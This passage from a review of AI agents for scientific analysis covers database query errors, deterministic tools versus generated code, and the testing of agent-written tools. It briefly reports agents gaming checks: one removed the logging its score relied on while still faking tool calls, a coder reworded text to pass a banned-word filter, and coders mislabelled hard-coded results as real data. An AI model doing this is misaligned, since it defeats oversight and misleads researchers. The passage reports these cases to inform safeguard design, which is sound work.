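Species errors are easier to catch. The mouse version of the p53 gene, Trp53, is on chromosome 11, so a query about the human gene that leaves out the species can return an accurate mouse record that gives the wrong chromosome for humans. Software can compare the species in the record with the one in the question and reject a mismatch.

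An outdated database release can give a different number for the same record. The human TP53 gene, for example, starts almost 97,000 positions further along chromosome 17 in the current reference genome, GRCh38, than in the previous one, GRCh37. If an agent takes the gene's position from one version and looks it up in the other, it lands outside the gene. GeneTuring's questions about DNA positions didn't specify a reference genome, so Jin and colleagues gave half marks for the right chromosome with the wrong position.

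Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, warn that a system can cite a real source and still apply it to the wrong organism or database release. They recommend recording the database, its release and any thresholds before interpreting a result. Software can then block positions from different releases from being combined until it has converted them.

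### Empty responses

A query can return no results because it searched the wrong field, even when matching records exist. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a search for influenza A sequences from Korea. Three sequences matched, but their location field was blank and their region field contained only "Asia". "Korea" appeared in the name of the virus, such as A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2). A filter on the location field would return none of them, and an agent could easily report that no such sequences existed.

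Programming interfaces can also leave out information that the database holds. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, the interface to BiGG Models, a collection of metabolic models, returned an empty organism field for one model, although the organism appeared elsewhere on the website.

One way to check an empty result is to try a different query. *MetaboT* (2025) describes an agent for small-molecule data that does this by retrieving the related parts of the database's schema and a similar earlier query, then writing a new version. If the new version returns results, the agent attributes the first failure to a badly built query. This is a reasonable test, but the new query may have returned results only because it was broader.

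A stronger check is to test the same filters on a record that should match. If the search misses a known Korean sequence, the user can't infer from a count of zero whether others exist. If the search finds it, the agent can report that it found no other matching record in that database on that date, which is a narrower claim than saying that none exists.

### Valid queries that answer a different question

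Suppose a user asks which genes p53 switches on, but the model writes a query for the proteins that bind to p53. The query would still return a list of plausible names. MDM2, for example, is a correct answer to both questions, because p53 activates the MDM2 gene and also binds to the MDM2 protein, so seeing it in the results wouldn't reveal the mistake.

One proposed defence uses an ontology, a machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a database and how they relate. If an ontology allows birth dates only for people, and no city is a person, software can flag a query for Dublin's birth date. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) gives this example and another in which the checks miss the error. Asked who founded Dublin, a model writes a query for people born there. The query passes every check because the ontology permits that link between people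 and a place, even though it answers the wrong question.

They also tested such checks on queries that several models wrote for UniProt. When the checks used UniProt's official ontology, their flags on real answers were only marginally more precise than random ones. These checks also flagged more correct answers than checks that used an ontology derived from the data. Published ontologies often don't describe everything in a database, so a correct query can fail a check because it uses a property missing from the ontology. False alarms can do harm because a flag makes the agent try again, and the agent may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

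The remaining options need someone who understands the question. That person can compare a plain-English version of the query with the original request. For repeated questions, scientists can write a query template and let the model fill in only the names. They can then test the template on cases where the intended question has a different answer from the questions likely to be confused with it.

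### How accurately agents query databases

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the model and the interface. Nasri and colleagues wrote 120 searches for virus sequences, many with several filters, such as host, country and collection date. They found the correct counts by hand on NCBI's website. Six agents ran each search three times, first with their usual tools and then with gget virus, a program that reproduces the website's filters in code. A run was correct only if it returned the exact count.

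| Agent | Accuracy with usual tools | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Without the program, accuracy dropped sharply once a search had more than three or four filters. Undercounts often came from downloads that stopped partway, because the standard interface returns at most 1,000 records at a time. With the program, the most common remaining error was that an agent filtered a correct result again, incorrectly. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro did not use the program, despite being instructed to.

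The same group built the searches and the program, and the reference counts come from the website that the program imitates. The scores therefore measure agreement with NCBI's website, and a correct count could still include the wrong records. But the gain for Claude Sonnet 4 is far too large for these concerns to explain. Better models have closed much of the gap by themselves, but GPT-5.5 still makes an error in 8.7% of runs, which is a lot for a step that supplies the data for all later steps.

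Using formal query languages involves a similar trade-off. Makarov and colleagues compared 21 ways of querying Open Targets with five models, mostly from 2024. When simply asked to write the query, the models failed on nearly all complex questions, even when the prompt included the full schema. Fixed templates were 100% accurate, but adapting them to a new database takes a lot of human work. Systems in which several agents challenged each other's output and consulted the user were 83% to 98% accurate with the best model.

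*SPARQL-LLM* (2025) reports a harder test that ran 126 example queries from UniProt's website against the live database. The system scored 0.414 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when results are missing or wrong.

### How GeneAgent checks its own statements

The same lookups can test what a model has already written. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for gene-set analysis, in which biologists try to explain what a group of genes has in common. For example, if an experiment shows that 40 genes are unusually active in a tumour, a biologist would want to know which process they share.

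GeneAgent first prompts GPT-4 for a process name and a written explanation. It then turns the name into testable claims, for example that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a certain kind of cell signalling. A checking component uses the gene symbols in each claim to retrieve the genes' recorded functions from biological databases. It compares these functions with the claim and labels the claim supported, partially supported or refuted.

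After checking the name, GeneAgent keeps or changes it and revises the explanation to match. It then extracts claims from the new explanation, checks them, and checks the name again. Finally, it uses both sets of verdicts to write the final version. The evidence comes from databases, but GPT-4 decides whether it fits each claim, so the check depends partly on the model's judgment.

Wang and colleagues ran GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets, which produced 15,903 claims. The checker returned a report for 99.6% of the claims, and the rest lacked the gene names needed for a search. Of the claims with a report, 84% were supported, 1% were partially supported, 8% were refuted and 7% got no clear verdict. In 794 gene sets, at least one claim lacked full support, and GeneAgent changed its output for 703 of these sets.

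Human reviewers checked the verdicts on all 132 claims from ten randomly chosen gene sets and judged 122 of them (92%) correct. The reviewers judged each verdict against the evidence that GeneAgent had retrieved, so they could catch a misreading of that evidence, but would count a faithful reading of an incomplete or wrong record as correct. The ten sets also came from a single collection, based on cancer proteins. The checker refuted 21% of the claims in this sample, compared with 8% overall, so the 92% may not hold for all the claims.

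Wang and colleagues also had to stop GeneAgent from looking up the answers during the evaluation. Many of the gene sets came from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and the search tool g:Profiler can retrieve their official names directly, so they turned it off for those sets. For sets from another collection, MSigDB, they blocked the MSigDB data in a second search tool. All the gene sets were released in 2023 or later, after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. These measures make the test fairer, but the checker could still have found some of the same knowledge elsewhere, since NCBI's gene records also list Gene Ontology terms.

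The checks improved the names modestly. On a scale where 1 is identical in meaning to the official name, the average for the Gene Ontology sets rose from 0.689 for GPT-4 alone to 0.705 for GeneAgent. GeneAgent produced 170 names that scored above 0.9, compared with 104 for GPT-4, and 15 perfect matches, compared with 3. Two experts compared the systems on seven new gene sets from mouse skin cancer cells and mostly preferred GeneAgent. Neither system did well on one of these sets, where GeneAgent's answer, "cytosolic ribosome", covered only 13 of the 49 genes.

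### What agreement with a database shows

Support from several databases is stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose a database supports 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a claim is equally likely to be true or false beforehand. Support from one database raises the odds that the claim is true to 9 to 1, or 90%. A second, independent database with the same error rates multiplies the odds by nine again:

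(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 81

Odds of 81 to 1 correspond to a probability of almost 99%. But if the second database copies its entries from the first, its support adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 90%.

Databases commonly copy records from one another, often deliberately. The main public archives of DNA sequences in the United States, Europe and Japan synchronise their records, so finding a sequence in all three is no stronger evidence than finding it in one. GeneAgent's 18 databases include KEGG and Reactome twice because it reaches each through two search tools. But it made only about 1.2 database lookups per claim, so most verdicts rested on a single lookup. GPT-4 may also have learned a claim from text based on the same databases. Agreement then shows that the model reproduced the entry correctly, which helps catch invented claims but doesn't test whether the entry is right.

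Database entries are sometimes wrong. Singh and colleagues found that AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, listed "Progenome" as a habitat when it is actually a collection of genomes. An agent that checked a statement about habitats against this entry would confirm the mistake. A correct entry can also fail to fully support a statement. Ang and colleagues point out that finding a resistance gene in a bacterium doesn't prove that the bacterium resists the drug. Resistance depends on factors such as how active the gene is, and confirming it requires a laboratory test.

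If a finding is new, a true statement about it may not be in any database yet. Wang and colleagues report that GeneAgent sometimes rejected an accurate name for a gene set because its databases covered too little, and sometimes accepted a poor one after consulting an unsuitable database. Some of its pathway data was several years old, including a 2021 version of KEGG. These gaps limit the method where biologists need it most, because many gene sets that interest them overlap only slightly with known functions. A system that revises every unsupported claim will tend to replace correct but unfamiliar explanations with familiar ones.

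A checker should distinguish between a record that contradicts a claim and a search that finds nothing about it. *BioInsight* (2026) describes an agent that makes this distinction when studying groups of proteins. If UniProt has no description of a protein's function, the agent omits the explanation or marks it unavailable. If the data point to a biological pathway that few papers mention, the agent keeps the pathway in the results and labels the interpretation as exploratory.

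## Fixed analysis procedures compared with code written for each run

Once an agent has the right data, it can analyse them by writing a new program for each request or by choosing settings for a program that scientists have already written and tested. Adamidis and colleagues compared these two designs for analysing photoluminescence, the light that a material gives off after a laser excites it. An instrument records how bright the light is at each wavelength, and the researcher fits a curve to the peak to find its height and position.

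A common question is how fast the peak grows as the laser gets stronger. The usual model is

intensity = a × (laser power)^b

where a is a constant and b is the exponent the researcher wants. If b is 1, doubling the power doubles the intensity. Physicists use b as a clue to the process that produces the light, so they need a value they can rely on.

### The two designs as formulas

When a model writes the analysis code itself, the result is

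R = f(D, P, τ, s)

D is the dataset and P is the prompt. The temperature, τ, controls how often the model picks less probable words, and the random seed, s, determines which words it picks in a particular run. The function f covers everything the model does with these inputs, including choosing a method, and R is the result. A new seed can therefore change the method as well as the result.

Adamidis and colleagues call their alternative typed mediation. It splits the work into two steps:

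x = m(D, P, S)

R = T(D, x)

S is the tool's schema, m is how the model chooses settings, and x is the settings it chooses. The tool, T, applies one fixed procedure to the data, D, so the result, R, stays the same if D and x do. The formula for x omits the temperature and the seed, but the model's choice depends on both.

The variation between runs then has two parts:

total variance = selection variance + execution variance

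The execution variance is zero because the tool is deterministic. The selection variance is close to zero only if the schema leaves the model little to choose. If the model misreads the magnification in one of ten runs of the microscope example, nine runs return 600 nanometres and one returns 6,000. The standard deviation is then 1,620 nanometres, all of it from selection.

### Four runs on each of four platforms

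For the comparison, Adamidis and colleagues exported one dataset as a CSV file. In a single prompt, they asked for a fit at every laser power, the intensity and position of each peak, and the exponent b. They ran the prompt four times on their platform, FORTHought, which uses the fixed tool, and four times on each of three commercial models that wrote their own code.

| Platform | Valid runs | Range of b | Standard deviation of b | Spread in peak intensity | Average time |
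|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTHought | 4 of 4 | 1.025 | 0.000 | under 0.01% | 34 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899–1.000 | 0.041 | 54.8% | 4 min 21 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001–1.025 | 0.010 | 30.1% | 5 min 15 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | about 0.24, from invalid fits | – | – | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 changed its method from run to run. It found one peak in the first run and two in the others. It subtracted the background light with a straight line in one run and various curves in others. With GPT-5.5's lowest value of b, doubling the laser power multiplies the intensity by 1.86, compared with 2.03 with the fixed tool's value.

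Claude Sonnet 4.6 always found one peak, but in most runs it was the wrong one. It also fitted a different wavelength range each time, between 122 and 145 nanometres wide. Gemini 3.1 Pro never converted the units of the exported data, so its fits centred on the wrong part of the spectrum.

The fixed tool's output files were identical byte for byte in two runs. In a third run, rounding in the computer's arithmetic changed the fifth decimal place of one coefficient. The results were the same for practical purposes, but a check for identical files would have failed.

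All of Claude's values for the exponent b lie within 0.024 of the tool's, which is less than the fit's uncertainty of ±0.027. Yet most of them came from the wrong peak, so a plausible exponent doesn't show that the analysis was right. Adamidis and colleagues fitted the data separately with a different curve and a different range of wavelengths, and got 1.036. That is also within the uncertainty, which suggests that the tool's answer doesn't depend heavily on those two choices.

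### Building a tool from interviews

The fixed tool copies the routine of one doctoral student, who had refined it over four years without writing it down. The developers first built a version from their own assumptions. They then asked her thirty questions over two sessions, and seven of her answers contradicted what they had built.

For example, she fitted each peak with a Voigt curve, which suits noisy spectra better than the Lorentzian curve they had used. She measured intensity as the height of the peak, where they had used the area under the fitted curve. She fitted two power laws instead of one, split near 10 microwatts, where the light stops growing at the same rate. She also kept the outlying points they had removed.

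The first version was already deterministic. It would have returned the same numbers every time, using a procedure that the researcher didn't follow.

Most of the effort went into validation. A first version of such a tool takes about an hour to write, but the researcher then has to run it on real data, find what is wrong and test each correction. The final exponent matched her manual result to within 0.02, and an analysis that had taken her about two weeks now takes minutes.

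That match shows that the developers copied her method faithfully. It doesn't test the method, because she supplied both the method and the reference answer. If her method had a systematic error, the tool would repeat it in every analysis.

### Why the tool runs in the laboratory

The photoluminescence files use a proprietary format that only one licensed program can open, and the licence covers a single workstation. The institution also forbids researchers from uploading raw experimental files to outside services. The tool therefore has to run on that workstation, although the model that calls it can run elsewhere. Adamidis and colleagues conclude that scientific tools in general must be installed locally. Their conclusion is convincing for licensed software and for instruments with their own calibration files, but less so for open-source programs and public data, which can be used almost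 anywhere.

Local installation also protects privacy only in part, because a model in the cloud still receives the prompt and whatever the tool returns. *ChatSpatial* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) notes that even descriptions of a clinical dataset may be too sensitive to send to an outside provider. Running the model locally would avoid this, though a local model may reason less well.

### Giving the model the method

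The test can't separate the benefit of fixed code from the benefit of specifying the method, because the tool contained the researcher's answers to thirty questions, while the commercial models received only a data file and a short prompt. The models' results might have varied less if the prompt had specified which curve to fit and which peak to use. Adamidis and colleagues limit their claim to this one task under ordinary use.

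Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested something close to the missing comparison. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents reproduced every value except one that the study had misprinted. With only the written methods, they matched about 1% of the coefficients exactly, but got both the direction and the statistical significance right for 69% and 78% of them.

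The exact matches failed largely because the published methods left out small decisions. For instance, the income data used 999,996 to mean that a person hadn't answered, and the original code showed how to handle that value but the article didn't. The doctoral student's undocumented habits are the same kind of missing information. A fuller prompt would probably have helped the commercial models choose the right peak, but it might not have made their numbers identical.

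A larger experiment points to the same stage of the work. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a dataset of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine the files, identify reappointments and test whether the reappointment rate depended on the number of appointments. Each model ran ten times with each combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for 480 attempts in total.

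The code almost always produced files in the right format. The differences arose mainly in data preparation, where the models varied in how they sorted records and treated missing values, or left out some files. These choices produced distinct clusters of results. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst did, but the estimated slope varied in size and direction, and a few runs could have led to the opposite conclusion. Results varied even at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature is not a reliable fix.

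The instructions deliberately left some details open, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst might. The models also wrote their code in one attempt, whereas an agent would see errors and revise. The 480 attempts are much stronger evidence of variation than the twelve commercial runs on photoluminescence, but they too come from one dataset.

### Variation in the settings a model chooses

With a fixed tool, any remaining variation comes from the model's choice of settings. This variation can be measured in ChatSpatial, which Yang and colleagues built to analyse spatial transcriptomics data (records of gene activity at different points in a tissue). ChatSpatial offers more than 60 methods through 20 tools. The team gave eight requests to three small models, ten times each, at the highest temperature they used.

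The models chose the same tool for a given request in all 240 trials, which Adamidis and colleagues cite in support of typed mediation. But each request clearly pointed to one tool, and the models were much less consistent in the settings they chose. Average agreement was 75.7% for settings with a fixed list of options, ranging from 58.3% for GPT-5 Mini to 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 58.3% for free-text settings.

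These settings can include the statistical method, so two runs can call the same tool and perform different analyses. The photoluminescence tool avoids this by fixing the method inside T. A tool that offers more methods leaves more of the scientific decision to the model.

The fixed tools still had a practical advantage. When the same three models wrote Python code for six of the requests, 41.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs and 15.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failed to run because of syntax errors. GPT-5 Mini often wrote no code at all. These models were small and worked without documentation, and more capable ones would probably do better.

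A fixed procedure can also repeat the same wrong setting in every run. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for genetic data in which the model only extracts the user's intent, such as which populations and chromosomes to compare. Ordinary software turns that intent into a workflow, so the same intent always produces the same workflow.

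In a test of 150 questions, the best model got every part of the intent right 83% of the time, up from 44% before it had reference documents written by specialists. It made no mistakes when questions used official codes or common names. When it had to infer the relevant genes from a phrase such as "breast cancer susceptibility", it was right 87% of the time. If the model made a mistake, the software would run the wrong analysis. The system therefore shows users its plan before running anything, so they have a chance to catch the error.

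A fixed tool has even less control over what the model writes afterwards. In another part of their study, Alizadeh and colleagues instructed Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. A laboratory that wants repeatable conclusions also needs a fixed rule for deciding whether the estimates support the hypothesis.

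### Saving generated code and running it again

A third option, which Adamidis and colleagues didn't test, is for a model to write the analysis code once and for the laboratory to save it and run it on later data without the model. This removes the same variation as a fixed tool and takes less work to set up. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for business tasks, in which generated code must pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before anyone uses it.

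Code may work only on the data it was written for. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution of Recurring Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) turned successful agent runs into reusable workflows for everyday tasks, such as changing an alarm. They tested the workflows on ten new cases of each of three kinds of task. Workflows built from a single run solved all ten cases for one kind but only four and two for the others, because the procedure included details specific to that run. Workflows built from three runs solved every case. In spectroscopy, the same mistake might be using a range of wavelengths that contains the peak in the first sample but misses it in the next.

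Saved code also depends on other software. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three coding agents write 300 projects, then ran each one on a clean computer with only the packages the agent had listed. Overall, 68.3% of the projects worked, and 89.2% of those in Python did. The projects typically listed three packages but loaded an average of 37. Most failures came from faults in the code itself, which a first run would have exposed, so saved analyses that have already run successfully should fail less often. But a laboratory still needs to save the exact version of every package, because an update could change the result.

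A working script also isn't automatically an approved method. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of data from the GlueX particle-physics experiment, recommends that any workflow open to agents have an owner with scientific authority over it, limits on its parameters and a defined software environment. Saved code that meets these conditions and passes review is hard to distinguish from a fixed tool, except by the origin of its method. The photoluminescence tool began with a researcher's routine, whereas saved code begins with a model's guess.

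Some systems combine fixed procedures with code written for each run. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes an agent that works in notebooks built from templates. The notebooks call established statistical software and contain little new code, so they are easier to review. People can also download and rerun them.

### When new code is the better choice

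A fixed procedure requires someone to know which procedure to fix, and often nobody does. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that searches for a physical model to explain data from quantum experiments. It drafts hypotheses and a research plan, writes the computational tools it needs and then runs the analysis. People can check its work between these stages. A tool limited to one established model would be no use for this search. This is why Menzo and colleagues recommend free-form code while a method is still changing.

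New code can also reveal uncertainty that repeated runs of a fixed tool don't show. The photoluminescence tool returned the same exponent four times, but the fit still had an uncertainty of ±0.027. Agreement between runs of the same procedure doesn't show how much the answer would change under another reasonable one.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used this variation deliberately in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Four models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in 4,946 runs in total. Another model checked whether the analyses were valid and accepted about two-thirds of them. On a question about television news and political views, even the accepted analyses found effects in opposite directions. A single fixed analysis would have produced one of these results without showing that other analyses contradicted it.

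*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes a way to judge how unusual a published result is. Agents carry out many plausible analyses of the same data, and the published result is compared with theirs. When applied to 42 human teams' analyses of one immigration dataset, this method placed 13.5% of those analyses in the most extreme 5% of the range.

The risk is that someone runs many analyses and reports only the one they like. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the share of favourable conclusions was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the models were strongly encouraged to look for support for the hypothesis than when they were told it was implausible.

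An agent can cause a similar problem without any such instruction. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) considers an agent that looks at the data and then decides whether to study teenagers or adults. Suppose neither group shows a real effect, and the agent tests both and reports the stronger result. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is

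1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

Testing ten independent groups at the 5% level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false positive, although the chance would still appear to be 5% from the reported p-value. A sensible approach is to explore with new code, then settle on a fixed procedure and apply it to data not used to choose it.

### Organising research agents like database systems

A real project moves back and forth between exploration and fixed procedures. *Confining Nondeterminism* (Kim and Ailamaki, July 2026) proposes a design for handling both, modelled on database systems. In this design, a project is a plan of connected steps. The model can edit the plan and write code for new steps, but only a deterministic program can run the steps. That program also keeps every version of the code, the data and the results.

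In their example, a researcher wants to know whether adding altered copies of training images makes an image classifier more accurate. The model writes a script to alter the images and adds steps to train and test the classifier. If the researcher later improves that script, the system marks the affected training run, test and comparison as out of date, but not the results obtained without altered images. The model can't write an accuracy figure, such as 94%, directly into the project's record. It can only add a step that measures the accuracy, and the system records the result.

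The design also deals with selection variance. When someone repeats a request and nothing relevant in the project has changed, the system reuses the model's earlier edit. Repeated requests therefore give the same result even though the model remains unpredictable, but the system will also reuse a poor first edit.

This is a proposal, and Kim and Ailamaki have yet to publish results from a prototype. One of their rules requires repeated steps to produce byte-identical files, a standard the photoluminescence tool did not quite meet. A working system would probably need to allow for small rounding differences.

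The comparison with databases also has a limit, because the choice of plan can change a research result. A database's optimiser chooses how to carry out a query and sometimes chooses badly. Kim and Ailamaki point out that users can trust the database anyway, because every plan available to the optimiser gives the same answer and a bad choice only makes the query slower. In research, subtracting the background with a straight line or with a curve can give different exponents, and a deterministic system would reproduce either one exactly.

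## Testing and reviewing new tools written by agents

When an agent's toolkit doesn't cover a question, the agent can write new code and save it as a tool for later analyses. A saved tool needs careful testing because the agent may use it many times, and a mistake in it can spoil every result that depends on it.

Tools written by people can also contain errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes auto_research, a system for X-ray astronomy that relied on a human-written routine for preparing satellite data. An indexing error in the routine left out one of the satellite's three detectors. The routine also added uncertainties directly instead of adding their squares, which makes the combined uncertainty too large. A person eventually reported the errors.

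### Tools that work once and then fail

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested whether the tools that agents leave behind work. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, complete sessions of 11 related tasks, such as decoding an unfamiliar file format or fitting a curve, and write tools as it went. They saved the tools' source code and ran each tool on 10 to 22 inputs that the model had never seen. Of the 222 tools, 215 gave no correct outputs.

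Hand-written programs passed all 16 sets of tests, so the inputs weren't impossibly hard. One tool Haiku wrote, for checking records against a set of rules, got every input right in three separate runs. The defective tools often ran without crashing but returned wrong values.

The benchmark graded the answer to each task and not the tool behind it, so nothing in the sessions revealed this problem. In one session, the model wrote a decoder and passed half of the graded tasks, but the decoder failed all 12 unseen inputs. A tool can work only on the example the model used when writing it. The overall pass rates did not reveal the problem either, since sessions that produced these tools passed 31% to 34% of their graded tasks and sessions in which the model wrote no tools passed 34%.

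*Tool-Genesis* (2026), another benchmark of tool writing, also criticizes scoring tools by task success, because a failed task doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the request, got the interface wrong or made a programming mistake.

The figure of 215 out of 222 comes from one small model, and larger models would probably do better. But Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also describe a tool written by a Claude Sonnet model that failed on every unseen input, although the session that produced it scored 95%.

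### Tests against answers that already exist

Testing is easiest when someone has already published the correct output. *Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns the code behind a research paper into MCP tools. It runs the tutorials that come with the code, converts their steps into functions and checks that each function reproduces the tutorial's numbers and figures. When a function fails, an agent tries to repair it. The system leaves out any function that keeps failing and locks the rest so they can't change between uses.

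Paper2Agent took about three hours to make 22 tools from the code for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. An agent with these tools correctly answered all 15 questions from the tutorial and all 15 new ones. Claude Code, working directly from the AlphaGenome code, correctly answered 9 of the tutorial questions and 12 of the new ones. Both used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so the gap may be smaller with newer models.

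In the Paper2Agent tests, an answer counted as correct if it matched what a person got by running the original code. As with the photoluminescence tool, this checks whether the copy is accurate but doesn't test the underlying method. Paper2Agent also needs existing code that works and is well documented.

ToolUniverse, the collection an agent used to look for an alternative to lovastatin, had grown to more than 2,700 tools by July 2026. In *ToolUniverse*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a component called Tool Discoverer that writes new tools from plain-English descriptions. An automatic evaluator scores each tool from 0 to 10 on qualities such as reliability and test coverage. The system revises the tool until the tool scores 9 or the attempts run out.

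A human expert then reviews the tool. If it connects to an official database, the expert checks that it returns the same records as the database. If it runs a published method, it has to reproduce the published behaviour. If there is no such reference, the expert judges whether examples of its inputs and outputs make scientific sense.

Gao and colleagues found that ToolUniverse raised accuracy on a set of biomedical database questions from 56.7% to 78.3% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, and from 81.1% to 92.8% for one using GPT-5.5. These gains are for the collection as a whole, so a number of its tools could still be defective. Singh and colleagues audited 15 ToolUniverse tools and found 91 failures, which suggests that faults can survive this kind of review.

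### How auto_research is organised

The auto_research system analyses data from the Imaging X-ray Polarimetry Explorer (IXPE), a satellite that measures how strongly X-rays are polarized, meaning how much their waves line up in one direction. Across four analyses, one of which reproduced published measurements, it wrote 13 tools and extended four others. It has to test its tools even though a new research question usually has no published answer to compare with.

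Six roles share the work. A coordinating model receives the scientist's request, assigns tasks and judges the results. Librarians search the literature. Two analysts from different providers study the data and debate their findings, and an analyst lead settles disagreements. When the lead decides that the toolkit lacks something, it writes a brief for a coder, which writes the tool. A code reviewer from another provider then examines the tool.

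The software is in two version-controlled repositories. One contains the analysis tools. The other contains the orchestration code that runs the agents and the checks, and the agents can't access it. Zhou cites an experiment that shows why this separation matters. Researchers scored a self-modifying agent on how rarely it faked tool calls. The agent removed the logging that the score relied on, so it got a perfect score while still faking calls.

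The tool repository has two parallel versions, a working branch and a trusted branch. The pipeline saves each accepted tool to the working branch as a single commit (a recorded set of changes), and only a person can promote it to the trusted branch. Analyses can use tools from the working branch, so human approval doesn't protect results produced before a tool is promoted. Those results depend on the tool gate and the code review.

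### Tests that need no known answer

The lead's brief asks the coder to test properties that any correct result should have. The simplest is determinism.

Another test splits the data, analyses the parts and checks that combining them gives the same result as analysing everything at once. Astronomers calculate the degree of polarization as

√(Q² + U²) ÷ I

where I is the total intensity, and Q and U together describe the strength and direction of the polarization. Suppose an observation has two halves, each with an intensity of 1,000. The first has Q = 40 and U = 0, and the second has Q = 0 and U = 40, so each half is 4% polarized. For the whole observation, Q and U are both 40 and the intensity is 2,000:

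√(40² + 40²) ÷ 2,000 = 2.8%

The result is lower because the two halves are polarized in different directions. A tool that simply averaged the halves would report 4% every time, so it would pass the determinism test but fail the splitting test.

An error can pass both checks if it occurs in every run and in every part of the data, as when a tool reverses the sign of the polarization angle, so that +20° becomes −20°. Comparing the tool with an established program would reveal the mistake, and so would testing whether the tool recovers a known angle from simulated data. In auto_research, an analyst prepares such data beforehand with existing tools and labels it as synthetic.

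The brief can also set limits on plausible results. None of these tests proves that a tool is correct, and a comparison with another program is only as reliable as that program. For example, a new tool that matched the faulty data routine would have been missing the same detector.

### The seven checks of the tool gate

When the coder submits a tool, the gate applies seven automatic checks.

| Check | What the gate requires |
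|---|---|
| Determinism | Every test has the same outcome in two runs, and a test of each science tool compares two runs on real data |
| Tests | The new or changed tests pass, and there is at least one |
| Banned vocabulary | The text contains none of 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "mock data", "placeholder" and "for now" |
| Data-fabricating code | There are no placeholder functions or added binary data |
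| Parseability | Python can read every changed Python file |
| Structure | The tool has a description and a test file, and the changes are in permitted locations |
| Provenance | Figures exist, and the pipeline's records include the files and numbers that the tool produces |

The comparison on real data allows a small tolerance, so it avoids the rounding problem that affected the photoluminescence tool. The provenance check covers the records that the report validator later relies on.

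The gate flags random-number generators and hard-coded lists of values for the code reviewer but doesn't reject them, because some suspicious code has legitimate uses. For example, one auto_research tool uses random numbers to shuffle measurements 1,000 times and estimate how often a pattern would appear by chance.

The vocabulary check causes most of the gate's rejections. In 386 runs, the gate rejected 68 submissions, and 52 of these contained banned vocabulary. Some were false alarms, which usually do little harm because the coder can reword the text. But rewording can also get text that deserved rejection past the check. In one session, the lead told the coder that tests must never generate data, then later asked for a test with hand-picked values. The gate rejected the file for containing the word "synthetic". The coder changed only the wording to remove it, and both the gate and the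 reviewer accepted the test. This probably did no harm, because hand-picked values are normal in software tests.

### Review by a model from another provider

The code reviewer receives the brief, the code changes and the gate's report, and can read the rest of the toolkit. It decides whether the code does what the brief asks and whether the tests would expose a mistake. The reviewer has no memory of earlier submissions, because research has found that review agents are more likely to accept vulnerable code when they see claims of previous approval.

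The pipeline saves a tool only if both the gate and the reviewer accept it. After a rejection, the coder can revise the tool and try again, with five submissions allowed by default. The lead can also dispute an objection and ask the reviewer to reconsider. If the tool still isn't accepted, the attempt ends in a declared failure and the pipeline removes the code from the working branch.

The reviewer rejected one plotting tool that had passed the gate, because the tool treated a missing data file as an empty one and still reported success. It also rejected the second version, which didn't check that the file had the right columns, and accepted the third. In other sessions, the reviewer found test files with hard-coded scientific results that the coder had described as real data.

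### Results with 65 planted defects

To test the checks, Zhou inserted 65 defects into copies of the toolkit, one at a time, and submitted them to the gate and the reviewer. Another 69 changes with no planted defect served as controls.

| Type of defect | Number | Stopped by gate | Stopped by review | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without a banned phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
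| Wrong result, with a test that exposes it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result, with a test that misses it | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as an unjustified constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
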